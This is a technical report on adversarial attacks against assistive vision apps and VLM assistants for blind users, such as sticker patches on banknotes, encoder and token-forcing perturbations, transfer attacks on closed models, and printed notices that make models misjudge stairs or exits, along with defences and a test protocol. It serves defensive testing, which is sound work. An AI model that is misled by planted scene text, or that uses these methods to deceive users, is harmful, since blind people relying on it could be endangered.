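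Packages are the easiest of the three to attack with a sticker. They have flat printed faces with room for a large patch, and people hold them within a metre of the camera. At that distance, Yuan and Zhang's patches worked in 63% of nearly straight-on views. But a shopper who turns a package over to find the label will also photograph it from angles where the patch fails or is out of view.

A user can't turn a sign, and usually encounters it from further away. The lower success rates beyond 3 metres suggest that a patch would often fail at first and start to work as the user approached. For tools that follow written text, a readable notice is a simpler attack than a patch.

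There seems to be no published test in which someone held marked or mock banknotes in front of a phone and counted how often it announced the wrong denomination. Knaup and colleagues have published two attacks on banknote authentication, the second in *Fake Money, Real Threat* (2025), but neither concerns denominations. Balkanski and colleagues made bank software misread the amount on 19 of 111 cheques, but they used image files rather than printed cheques. They point out that an attacker can avoid printing by feeding the phone a file in place of the camera's picture. An attacker could do this when depositing a cheque on their own phone, but not when trying to cheat someone who is using hers.

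Huang and Chen's attack on the rupee app was also digital. Real notes bend, fold and wear, and fingers cover parts of them, which should make an attack less reliable. But denominations look alike, and a mark on a note can be much stronger than a faint digital change, which could make an attack easier. Developers who want to know how often a physical attack succeeds will have to measure it themselves.

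### A safe laboratory protocol

The test should never involve money in circulation. The tester can design and print an imaginary currency and train a copy of the app's network to recognise it. This avoids most legal problems and lets her mark the notes freely, but it tests the network and the camera, not the finished app, which wasn't trained on that currency. To test the app itself, she needs specimens that the issuing bank agrees she may use and mark. Rules on reproducing and marking money vary by country, so she should get written confirmation first. Packages and signs are simpler because she can print mock ones. She should number all marked objects, lock them away between sessions and destroy them at the end. She should send any pattern that works to the developer instead of publishing it.

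The test needs three versions of each object: unmarked, marked with the adversarial pattern, and marked with a random pattern of the same size, colours and position. Nichols and Jasper's white light shows why the random version matters. If a reader misreads 2% of unmarked notes, 9% of randomly marked ones and 12% of adversarial ones, most of the added errors come from having any mark at all. The developer can then do more good by training on scribbled notes than by studying attacks. Ordinary marks are worth testing anyway. Bayzidi and colleagues, in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, complain that researchers had neglected the stickers that vandals put on signs, and *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes attacks using only plain black or white stickers.

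The first stage needs no volunteers. The tester fixes each phone to a stand and photographs every object at set distances, angles and light levels, including dim light and glare. She should use several phones, including cheap and old models, because their image processing differs. Each phone should run the complete app, including its confidence threshold, and she should save the camera frames and the app's spoken output and record the app version with each result.

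In the second stage, blind and low-vision volunteers hold the tool themselves, since a stand can't reproduce the way they aim a camera. They should know that some objects carry misleading marks, agree to this in advance and be free to stop. Neither they nor the person who scores the recordings should know which objects are marked, and the objects should come in random order. No volunteer should spend real money, taste anything or walk towards a real stair on the tool's advice. An ethics committee should approve the plan, especially for tests outside the laboratory. Biton and colleagues ran their outdoor tests on university land, at times and places the university chose so that pedestrians and cars would be out of the way.

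The tester should report results per attempt and per session. An attempt is one request for an answer, and it ends in a correct announcement, a wrong one or an abstention. A session lasts until the volunteer accepts an answer or gives up. Suppose 100 sessions of three attempts each produce 24 wrong announcements, a spoken-error rate of 8%. If the errors fall in 24 different sessions and all other answers are correct, a user who trusts the majority of three is never misled. If there are three each in eight sessions, she is misled in all eight, and asking again makes her more certain of the wrong answer. As with ordinary photos, the margin of error should reflect the number of people, and here also the number of phones and separately made marks.

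## Testing assistants built on vision-language models

With a banknote classifier, a tester can list every possible error in advance and let software count them. An assistant built on a vision-language model might call a marked ten-euro note a twenty, a voucher or a bookmark, or get the number right and the currency wrong, so the tester has to decide which answers would mislead a user.

A VLM's errors can also sound more convincing than a classifier's, because a fooled VLM may describe a whole scene that isn't there instead of giving one wrong label. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example with a photo of a baseball player about to bat. After an attack with a budget of 8/255, a model with an ordinary vision encoder described a man in a wheelchair holding luggage. The language model writes fluently from whatever the encoder supplies,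 so a detailed description isn't necessarily accurate.

Researchers usually score such answers with a second language model, which compares them with a reference description. This works for errors as large as the man in the wheelchair but is risky for banknotes, because "a ten-euro note on a table" and "a twenty-euro note on a table" are nearly the same sentence. A developer should instead write down the one fact the user needs from each photo, such as the note's value or whether there are stairs ahead, and mark each answer as right, wrong or missing. She can then calculate a spoken-error rate as she would for a classifier. A VLM may give different answers to the same photo, so she should repeat each question. She should also vary the wording and have people check a sample of the scores.

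### Attacks on the vision encoder

Many VLMs share a public vision encoder. According to *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026), LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6, OpenFlamingo and one version of BLIP-2 all use the same CLIP encoder from OpenAI. Anyone can download this encoder and prepare a white-box attack on it without knowing anything about the language models in these systems. The same paper reports that photos altered to fool a classifier, with no further optimisation, also made VLMs mention the attacker's chosen object in about 30% of captions.

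Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, altered one photo until its embedding, the encoder's list of numbers for it, resembled that of another. If v is the encoder, x the original photo and z the photo whose description the attacker wants, the attack looks for an altered photo x′ that minimises

‖v(x′) − v(z)‖²

within the budget ε. The search takes 50 gradient steps, much as PGD does. The untargeted version pushes the embedding away from that of the original photo and accepts whatever description results.

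The attack takes little compute because it uses the image encoder without the language model. The encoders hold 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four open models that Zini and colleagues tested. On one of these models, attacking the encoder took about 100 seconds on a data-centre chip, while an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after 20 minutes.

The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photos, each randomly paired with another as its target. A perturbation budget of 0.05 allows pixel values to change by about 13 levels out of 255. A budget of 0.20 allows changes of 51 levels, which sighted people would probably notice.

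| Model | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision 3.2 2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM 7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Randomly pairing images with targets makes the targeted attack hard, since it may have to make the model mistake a dog in a meadow for a bedside lamp. Making it mistake a ten for a twenty might need a much smaller change, but the results don't show whether it does. The untargeted success rates may be somewhat too high, because a small language model judged whether the descriptions before and after the attack differed in meaning. Zini and colleagues also report no comparison with random noise, which might have changed some descriptions too.

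### Forcing particular words

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, aimed for exact words instead of a general meaning. A VLM writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole sentence is a product:

P(sentence) = P(t₁ | q, x′) × P(t₂ | q, x′, t₁) × P(t₃ | q, x′, t₁, t₂) × …

Here q is the user's question, x′ is the altered photo, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the sentence the attacker wants the model to produce. The attack changes the pixels to raise this product, which requires access to the whole model. Ordinary PGD failed on LLaVA, so the researchers replaced it with Adam, an optimiser that averages gradients over successive steps, and used a smooth function to keep the pixel changes within the budget.

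They combined five prompts, ten pictures and ten target sentences into 500 tests for each of four open models. The models wrote the target sentence about 90% of the time. Phi-3, an earlier relative of the Phi model that Zini and colleagues tested, did so 89% of the time. The 2% success rate in the encoder study may therefore reflect a weak attack more than a robust model, especially since quadrupling the budget didn't raise it.

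Wang and colleagues came closest to testing whether an assistant would miss a stair. Using 518 pictures, they asked each model whether a plainly visible object was present. Without an attack, the models wrongly said no in 0.3% to 6.7% of cases. An attack with a budget of only 4/255 raised this to at least 98.9%. In another test, an attack with the same budget made the models refuse 88% to 97% of questions that they could normally answer. The attack could also keep a model writing for at least 10,000 tokens, which would leave a blind user waiting for a useful answer.

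These results come from white-box attacks on image files. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations transfer poorly between different model designs, and that longer target sentences are harder to force a model to produce.

### Transfer to closed assistants

Be My AI relies on a closed OpenAI model, so an attacker has to prepare the image on public surrogate models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses five surrogates at once. Its attack matches the embedding of the whole photo to that of the target, and also matches groups of smaller regions. It varies brightness and colour balance during the search, much as EOT varies the viewpoint, so that the perturbation depends less on any one encoder.

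The tests used 1,000 image pairs per model and a budget of 16/255. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o gave the descriptions of the altered and target images a similarity score of at least 0.5. The success rates were 67% for GPT-5.4, 70% for GPT-5.5, 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 82% for Claude Opus 4.8, 79% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 78% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Newer models, added in August 2026, had rates of 56% to 61% for the three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Sol and Terra), 76% for Claude Opus 5 and 81% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Six open models averaged higher, at 86%. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also reports that direct transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones.

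These rates depend heavily on the budget and on what counts as success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, varied both in a test of 100 image pairs. They first covered parts of each image and asked the target model what the image showed, to find which regions most affected the model's answer. This took 121 queries per image.

| Model | 16/255, similarity ≥ 0.3 | 16/255, similarity ≥ 0.5 | 16/255, similarity ≥ 0.8 | 8/255, similarity ≥ 0.3 | 4/255, similarity ≥ 0.3 |
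|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 28% | 82% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 29% | 46% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 7% | 5% or less | 1% |

The headline figure of 97% comes from the largest budget and the loosest definition of success. Three people judged 300 answers from a version of the attack that never queried the target model and counted 77.7% as successes, close to the automatic score of 79.3%, so the headline figure is not an artefact of automatic scoring. With 100 pairs per model, the 95% confidence interval for Claude's 70% runs from 60% to 78%.

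The same attack can give very different results in two papers. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran an earlier method, FOA-Attack, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a budget of 16/255 and report a success rate of 20%. Jia and colleagues ran it on the same model with the same budget and report 47%, even though they defined success more strictly. The teams used different surrogates, which may explain the gap. A developer therefore can't treat a low published rate as a property of the model, because a better choice of surrogates might double it.

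Transferred perturbations seem much worse at producing exact words than at loosely changing the subject of a description. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tried two gradient-based transfer attacks on tasks that needed precise output, such as a correctly formatted software command, and neither ever succeeded. Making an assistant announce a ten as a twenty takes less precision than that but more than a loose change of subject. None of these transfer tests used banknotes.

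They also used files rather than printed objects, so they are most relevant to shared pictures. Compression during sharing may not help much. In a smaller test of 100 pairs per model, Jia and colleagues saved their altered images as JPEGs at quality 75, and the attack's average success rate on six closed models fell only from 86% to 80%. Developers should still send test images through the finished app, since it may resize them or add its own instructions to the model.

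### Readable text in the scene

Misleading text works because the model reads the words correctly but gives them too much weight. It doesn't rely on hidden weaknesses in the encoder. The text may be a false label, such as "decaf" on a jar of ordinary coffee, or an instruction to the model. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark called SCAM, in which false labels lowered the accuracy of 99 models by 26% on average. Handwritten labels worked about as well as ones added by software.

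Misleading text also still works in conditions that destroy a faint perturbation. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) took 600 pictures with misleading text added and blurred, rotated or shrank the text, lowered its contrast or changed its font, while keeping its meaning. These changes raised the share of questions that two VLMs answered correctly from 57% to only 65%. Deleting the text or changing its meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% for pictures with no added text. A cheap printer or a slightly blurred photo therefore offers little protection.

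Text can succeed where transferred perturbations fail. Chen and colleagues added one line of text to each image, giving the start of the answer they wanted, and refined the wording after each failure. This made GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro issue an unauthorised software command in at least 47% of tests. Instructions in the style of earlier attacks succeeded at most 18% of the time on the commercial models. However, these attackers edited image files and could query the model repeatedly, unlike someone who leaves a notice by a staircase.

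### Exit signs and stairs through smart glasses

The most relevant test for blind users is by Li and colleagues, who put printed notices in real indoor scenes and photographed them with Meta smart glasses. They first tested 12 models on 600 digital images, 100 for each of six tasks: giving the direction of an exit, judging whether it was safe to walk ahead near stairs, summarising a scene, explaining written material, describing a person and describing an event. GPT-5.2 wrote candidate notices of up to 15 words, and Li and colleagues chose those that worked best on digital images.

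They then took more than 200 photos with the glasses and gave them to the same 12 models. The glasses served only as a camera, so the results don't show how often Meta's own assistant would be fooled. An attack on the exit task counted as successful only if the model gave the wrong direction without attributing it to the notice. This rule is sensible because a user who hears that a sign describes the path as flat at least knows where the information comes from.

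The table's distance columns combine all six tasks. The task columns cover bright photos taken within 2 metres, and the figures after the arrows are success rates after a filter blurred suspicious text.

| Model | 1 m | 2.5 m | Wrong exit direction | Stairs judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7% | 28.6% | 100% → 11.5% | 100% → 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 28.6% | 16.7% | 96.1% → 2.5% | 61.5% → 3.8% |
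| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.2% | 14.3% | 76.9% → 7.6% | 100% → 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.1% | 4.8% | 3.8% → 0% | 19.2% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 28.6% | 23.0% → 0% | 88.4% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 29.7% | 53.8% → 7.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 0% | 0% | 61.5% → 11.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.9% | 4.8% | 26.9% → 0% | 7.6% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 0% | 0% | 61.5% → 23.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 2.4% | 0% | 23.0% → 3.8% |
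| Llama 4 Scout | 23.8% | 19.0% | 30.7% → 3.8% | 69.2% → 11.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 11.9% | 7.1% | 34.6% → 7.6% | 0% |

Distance affected the attack's success rate more than light or angle did. For the largest Qwen model, the rate fell from 67% to 29% when the distance increased from 1 to 2.5 metres, from 55% to 48% in dim light, and from 61% to 52% at a 45-degree viewing angle. The drop with distance offers little protection near a staircase, because the user walks towards the notice and may ask her question only when she is close.

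A notice in a photo may mislead a model on one task but not on another. Claude Sonnet 4 never gave the wrong exit direction but misjudged the stairs in 62% of photos. Gemini 3 Flash was never wrong about the stairs, but the notices made it describe people negatively in 92% of photos. Averaging the results over tasks would hide the failures that could injure someone. Larger models in the same family were often easier to mislead, perhaps because they are better at reading text in photos.

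This also seems to explain why the paper's abstract gives a maximum real-world success rate of 60% although five cells in the task results are 100%. (Two of those are for scene summarisation, where the notice made Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse every time.) Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the 60% is probably an average, since the rates for Qwen3-VL-235B at 1, 1.5 and 2 metres average 59.5% across all tasks.

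The 100% results are somewhat uncertain because the samples were probably small. Nearly all the task rates are fractions of 26, which suggests about 26 photos per model and task, and 26 successes out of 26 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 87%. Li and colleagues give no error rates for the same scenes without a notice or with a harmless one, so some models may have misjudged a few of the stairs anyway. The photos also came from fairly controlled indoor settings.

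Newer versions have replaced all six closed models in the table: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their success rates are not estimates for current models, which may be better at ignoring a suspicious notice or better at reading it. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that the weakness persisted in later models, but those now have successors, as do the Qwen models and the models that Jia and colleagues tested in August. However, a developer can keep an open model in a product for years, in which case its old rate is still informative. Anything that runs on a company's server needs retesting whenever the model version changes.

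### Blurring suspicious text

Li and colleagues' filter edits the photo before it reaches the VLM. Text-recognition software finds the words in the photo, and a language model scores each piece of text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. The filter then blurs any text that scores above 0.7. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the stair task, this reduced the attack's success rate from 88.4% to 7.6%, which would be a drop from 23 to 2 of 26 photos. With so few photos, the true rate after filtering could be as high as 24%. The blur presumably makes the words unreadable, unlike the milder blur that barely helped in Lu and colleagues' test.

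The filter has to recognise an attack by its wording, which attackers can change. A notice that reads "Level floor ahead" is a statement rather than an instruction, so it might score below 0.7. Both the text-recognition software and the scoring model are public, so an attacker could test different phrases beforehand until one gets through. Li and colleagues don't report a test against someone who knows about the filter.

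A filter could also mistake harmless signs for attacks, because many of the signs a blind person needs are instructions, such as "Use other door", "Mind the step" and "Do not enter". It would then remove them from the photo without telling the user. Li and colleagues acknowledge that too much blurring could remove useful information, but do not report how often their filter blurs ordinary signs or how many correct answers are lost as a result.

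Other defences against misleading text involve the same trade-off. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes a way to switch off the parts of a CLIP encoder that carry information about written words, which reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one percentage point. The paper recommends it where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text, which is rarely the case for a tool that reads signs aloud.

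Lu and colleagues make two copies of the picture, replace the suspicious text in each with a different irrelevant phrase, and ask the question again about each copy. If the two answers agree, the system uses that answer, and otherwise it keeps the original one. When the question depends on a harmless sign, the model should give conflicting or unusable answers for the edited copies, so the system keeps the correct original answer. But if someone has altered the sign itself, the system may keep the attacker's answer for the same reason.

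A developer who adds such a filter should test it on ordinary signs chosen with blind users, including exit signs, platform numbers, allergen labels and many warnings phrased as commands. She should ask the assistant the same questions with the filter on and off, and count the correct answers that become wrong or disappear. Malicious notices are rare, so even a low rate of wrongly hidden signs matters. If a filter hides 1% of harmless signs and a user encounters 10,000 of them for every malicious notice, it hides 100 harmless signs for each attack it has a chance to stop.

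## Choosing and checking defences

Defences act on every photo a user takes, but attackers alter very few of them, so a defence can do more harm than good. This happens, for example, if a scene-text filter hides a hundred harmless signs for each malicious notice it might catch. Before adopting a defence, a developer needs to know how it works, what it guarantees, how much it worsens results on ordinary photos and how it fails against an attacker who knows about it.

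Most defences train the model on altered images, reject images that look altered, or clean each image before it reaches the model. Published defences have a poor record. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later researchers showed to be ineffective.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it and adds the altered images, with their correct labels, to the lesson. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, write the goal, which comes from Mądry and colleagues, as

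min_θ E[ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ], where x′ ranges over all images with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is a training photo, y its label, f_θ the model with parameters θ, and L the loss. The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget ε. Finding it exactly would take far too long, so the training software approximates it with a few steps of PGD. It then adjusts θ to lower the average loss on the altered photos. With three PGD steps, training takes roughly four times as long. The finished model is no larger or slower, so this defence adds no delay or battery use for the user. However, it doesn't guarantee robustness, because a better attack may find errors that PGD missed.

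In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust ImageNet model classified 78.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 62.1% under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 model reached 93.6% on unaltered pictures and 75.3% under attack with a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the best model reached 75.1% and 44.8%. The leaderboard has no models from after 2024, so newer ones may do better.

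These figures are a poor guide to what a phone can do, because the best ImageNet model, a Swin-L, has about 197 million parameters, more than 50 times as many as MobileNet V2. Small networks can struggle with this kind of training. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the smallest network ended up giving the same answer for every picture.

Bunzel mainly wanted to measure how much clean accuracy robust models lose, which papers on these models rarely report. The 30 robust ImageNet models scored on average 8.5 percentage points below ordinary models with the same architecture. The worst lost 20.5 points, and one gained 0.4. Bunzel used the accuracy that the ordinary models reached with their original training recipes. Better recipes now exist, so a developer choosing a robust model today would probably lose more than 8.5 points.

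A rough calculation shows when a robust model is worth its lower accuracy on ordinary photos. Suppose an ordinary model gets every attacked photo wrong, while a robust one gets 46.7% of them right, the average for the 30 ImageNet models, but is 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photos. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better only if attackers alter more than 8.5 / (8.5 + 46.7), or about 15%, of all photos. If an error under attack were a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold would fall to about 1 photo in 550. That is still far above the rate of counterfeit notes, which is at most about 1 in 40,000.

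Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more on photos taken by blind people. Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 networks on such photos, including some that were adversarially trained. They did not attack the photos, so the table shows only clean accuracy.

| Network and training | ImageNet | Blind people's photos, no flaws | Blind people's photos, with flaws | All blind people's photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
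| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 47.7% | 37.1% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial, 4/255 | 62.4% | 31.9% | 19.5% | 27.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial, 8/255 | 47.9% | 25.7% | 16.0% | 21.6% |
| ResNet-50, with Gaussian noise | 73.0% | 40.6% | 30.2% | 36.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ordinary | 76.8% | 40.1% | 27.3% | 34.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, AdvProp | 77.1% | 44.9% | 34.2% | 40.5% |

Adversarial training at 4/255 reduced the ResNet-50's correct answers by about a fifth on ImageNet and by nearly half on flawed photos taken by blind people. A developer who checked only the ImageNet figure would badly underestimate the loss of accuracy. These are old models and the task has many classes, so a banknote reader might lose much less. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for banknotes.

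AdvProp also trains on perturbed images, but to improve accuracy on ordinary ones. It keeps separate normalisation statistics for the two kinds of image, and the finished model uses only those for ordinary images. On blind people's photos, it raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, which is small enough for a phone, by 5.6 points. It is the only method in the table that improved the tool for its users, though it may give little protection against a determined attacker.

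A model trained against faint changes may also fail against other kinds, and a cheat with a pen and some stickers can choose the most damaging kind. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of nine sources, describes a benchmark of 16 models and nine types of attack. When the attacker could choose the most damaging type, the models did worse than random guessing.

### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

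Certified robustness means proving that no attack within a stated size can succeed, rather than testing whether a known attack does. Randomised smoothing is the most widely applicable method, because it works with any classifier. The software makes many copies of the photo, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and announces the class with the most votes.

An attacker who moves the photo slightly also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote shares can change only by a limited amount. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the winner can't change if the attacker's change has an L2 size smaller than

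R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability of the winning class under noise, p_B is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Suppose σ is 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and a photo of a ten gives p_A = 0.9 for the ten and p_B = 0.1 for the twenty. Then R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32.

The faint attack on the two-note reader changed all 150,528 inputs by 2/255, which gives it an L2 size of √150,528 × 2/255, or about 3.04. That is more than nine times the certified radius of 0.32. A change of size 0.32, spread evenly over all the inputs, shifts each one by only about a fifth of one brightness level. A sticker that covers 2% of the picture and changes each value there by half the full range is even further outside the radius, with an L2 size of about 27.

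More votes don't solve the problem. The software estimates p_A from a sample, and even if 100,000 noisy copies all agreed, that would establish only that p_A is above about 0.9999 (at 99.9% confidence). With σ at 0.25, that limits the radius to about 0.95. A larger σ would extend the radius, but the added noise would obscure the numerals.

The method is also slow. Google's reader takes 150 milliseconds per frame, so processing 100 copies at that speed would take 15 seconds. The classifier must also work on very noisy images, which usually requires training on them. In Bafghi and Gurari's results, a ResNet-50 trained with Gaussian noise scored 6.5 points lower on blind people's photos than the ordinary version.

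A certificate means only that small changes to the image won't alter the answer, so a wrong answer, such as reading a blurred ten as a twenty, can be certified. The software that produces certificates can also be wrong. Talluri cites work that found bugs in three established neural network verifiers. For a banknote reader, smoothing is more useful in the laboratory, for measuring how far photos lie from a decision boundary, than as a feature of the app.

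### Cleaning the photo

Cleaning is attractive because the developer doesn't have to retrain anything. The tool blurs or compresses the photo, or adds noise to it, to try to destroy a faint perturbation while leaving the object recognisable. This worked against some of Kurakin and colleagues' perturbations, but JPEG compression did little against a more recent attack on closed vision-language models.

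*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports a surprisingly good result from adding random noise to photos before they reached LLaVA, an open VLM with an ordinary CLIP encoder. Under strong attack, the noise raised the model's scores from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and scores on unaltered pictures hardly fell. The noise moved the encoder's output for an attacked photo closer to its output for the original, raising the cosine similarity between the two from 0.53 to 0.71.

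This was a serious test because the attacker knew that the defence used noise and averaged over many noisy versions. But the researchers acknowledge that the benefit does not extend to an attacker with full access who adapts completely to the defence. They also found that warning an ordinary model in its prompt that the image might be adversarial helped only marginally.

Diffusion purification, a more elaborate form of cleaning, adds noise to the photo, then uses an image-generating network to remove both the noise and the perturbation. According to Talluri, its apparent robustness collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and accounted for the randomness, even when the system took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. It would also suit a banknote reader badly, because the network fills in plausible detail, which might include the wrong numeral on a blurred note,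 and would take too long to run on a phone.

Light cleaning of the image never removes a bold mark or a readable false label. Blurring strong enough to remove them would also remove the print the user needs.

### Detecting attacks and combining models

A detector examines the photo, or the classifier's response to it, and rejects photos that seem to have been tampered with. An attacker who knows about the detector can alter a photo in a way that fools both it and the classifier. The detector may also mistake unusual photos for attacks, and blind people's photos are unusual compared with most training data. If a detector wrongly rejected 5% of ordinary photos, someone who checks five banknotes a day would have to retake a photo about once every four days on average. There seems to be no published test of these false alarms on blind people's photos.

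An ensemble combines several models by vote. If three models each had an independent 10% chance of making the same error, a majority would make it only 2.8% of the time. But perturbations transfer between models, so the errors aren't independent, and an attacker with copies of all three can attack them together by adding up their losses. Three models also take about three times as much computation. An ensemble protects better if its models rely on different evidence, such as the printed numeral and the overall design.

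Combining models can also reduce the accuracy lost through adversarial training. Bunzel found that the robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 12 points below the best ordinary model. The smallest gap was 4.3 points, for a system that mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one, so a phone would have to run both.

### Defences against patches

Patch defences rely on the sticker covering only part of the picture. Some look for the sticker and mask it. Bunzel cites earlier work that searches for regions of high entropy, meaning dense and unpredictable detail, which adversarial patches typically have. Banknotes also have such detail, because their printers fill them with fine interlaced lines to deter forgers, so such a detector might mask the note.

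Another design can guarantee that a patch of a given width won't change the answer. The software classifies the photo many times, each time using only one narrow vertical band, and announces the class with the most votes. If each band is s pixels wide, a patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + s − 1 bands. At worst, every touched band switches its vote from the right class to the runner-up, so the answer is safe if the winner leads by more than 2(m + s − 1) votes.

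A photo 224 pixels wide can be divided into 224 overlapping bands, each 19 pixels wide, with the last ones wrapping around the edge. A patch 22 pixels wide can touch 40 of these bands, so the winning denomination must lead by more than 80 votes, for example 153 to 71. Such a lead may be rare for banknotes, because many bands contain no numeral and several denominations share a design. Classifying all 224 bands at 150 milliseconds each would take more than half a minute. Fewer, wider bands would be faster but give a weaker guarantee.

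Asking the user to turn the object is a cheaper safeguard against printed patches, but it has no guarantee and takes extra effort.

### Robust encoders for vision-language models

A developer who runs an open VLM can replace its vision encoder with an adversarially trained one. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* includes the most relevant test, because one of its datasets, VizWiz, consists of photos and questions from blind people. Another, TextVQA, tests whether a model can read text in photos, which users need for labels and signs. The attack columns show results under the study's strongest attack, with a budget of 8/255.

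| Encoder in LLaVA | Blind people's questions, no attack | Blind people's questions, attack | Text in photos, no attack | Text in photos, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ordinary) | 43.6% | 0% | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE | 43.7% | 23.9% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Sim-CLIP | 42.5% | 13.2% | 24.9% | 4.7% |
| AdvXL-H | 40.4% | 23.7% | 21.0% | 8.1% |

FARE loses 12 points on reading text. A developer who tested only on VizWiz, which consists of blind people's questions, would miss this loss, because FARE appears to add robustness there without lowering accuracy. VizWiz also accepts "unanswerable" as the right answer for many poor photos, so a model can score points there without recognising much. Each figure comes from 500 pictures, so the margin of error is up to about four points.

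Larger differences can come from the test setup. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues report 12.4% for FARE on VizWiz under the same type of attack and budget, about half the later figure. The later study retrained FARE to use higher-resolution pictures, which may explain part of the difference.

The type of training mattered more than the size of the encoder. An encoder trained adversarially on a huge collection of web pictures and captions answered 42.3% of the text questions without an attack, almost as many as ordinary CLIP, and 17.8% under attack. With a smaller version of this encoder, training the language side on attacked pictures as well raised the average score under attack across four question sets from 25.9% to 30.2%. The same training made a model with ordinary CLIP worse without an attack, and the model still scored zero under attack. Developers should therefore choose a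 robust encoder before spending money on adversarial training of the whole system.

Some robust encoders withstand only very small changes. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that one version of CLIP averaged 33.6% accuracy over 14 datasets under AutoAttack with a budget of just 1/255, compared with 56.1% without an attack. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) proposes a method that loses less accuracy on unaltered images, but still calls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness an open problem.

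Robust encoders can also be easier to fool with a misleading label, which is the most practical attack. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including six robust versions of CLIP, on photos of objects with misleading handwritten or printed labels. The robust versions scored 31.6% on average, lower than standard CLIP. They also did worse on a set of difficult but unaltered photos. SigLIP2, a newer family of encoders without adversarial training, did best overall. An assistant's users are much more likely to encounter a wrong label than a perturbation spread over every pixel, so a developer choosing between these encoders should probably pick SigLIP2 and test it on misleading labels.

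None of this is available to developers who rely on a closed model, such as the one behind Be My AI. They can only clean or check the model's inputs and outputs.

### Encrypting or hiding the model

Huang and Chen found models to attack by unpacking Android apps and looking for files named like TensorFlow Lite models. If at least 80% of a model's structure matched a public network, they treated that network as the developers' starting point.

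Encrypting the model file, giving it an unusual name, or starting from a less common network would defeat that search. Removing the readable list of classes also helps, since some of their attacks failed partly because that list was missing. These steps require little effort and have almost no effect on delay or battery, so developers of offline apps might as well take them.

Encrypting the model doesn't make the classifier any more robust. The app has to decrypt the model to run it, so an attacker with full control of his own phone can copy it from memory. He can also train a surrogate model on its outputs, as Huckelberry and colleagues did. A taxi driver who uses the app on his own phone to test which marks fool it needs neither a copy nor a surrogate. Attackers targeting Seeing AI can also use the encoder that Microsoft has published.

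Hiding a model also makes it harder for blind people's organisations and independent researchers to test it. A developer who encrypts the model can still give testers access under an agreement. If the model runs on a server, the developer can instead limit how many near-identical pictures one account can send, which slows query attacks and affects few ordinary users.

### Marks that help the classifier

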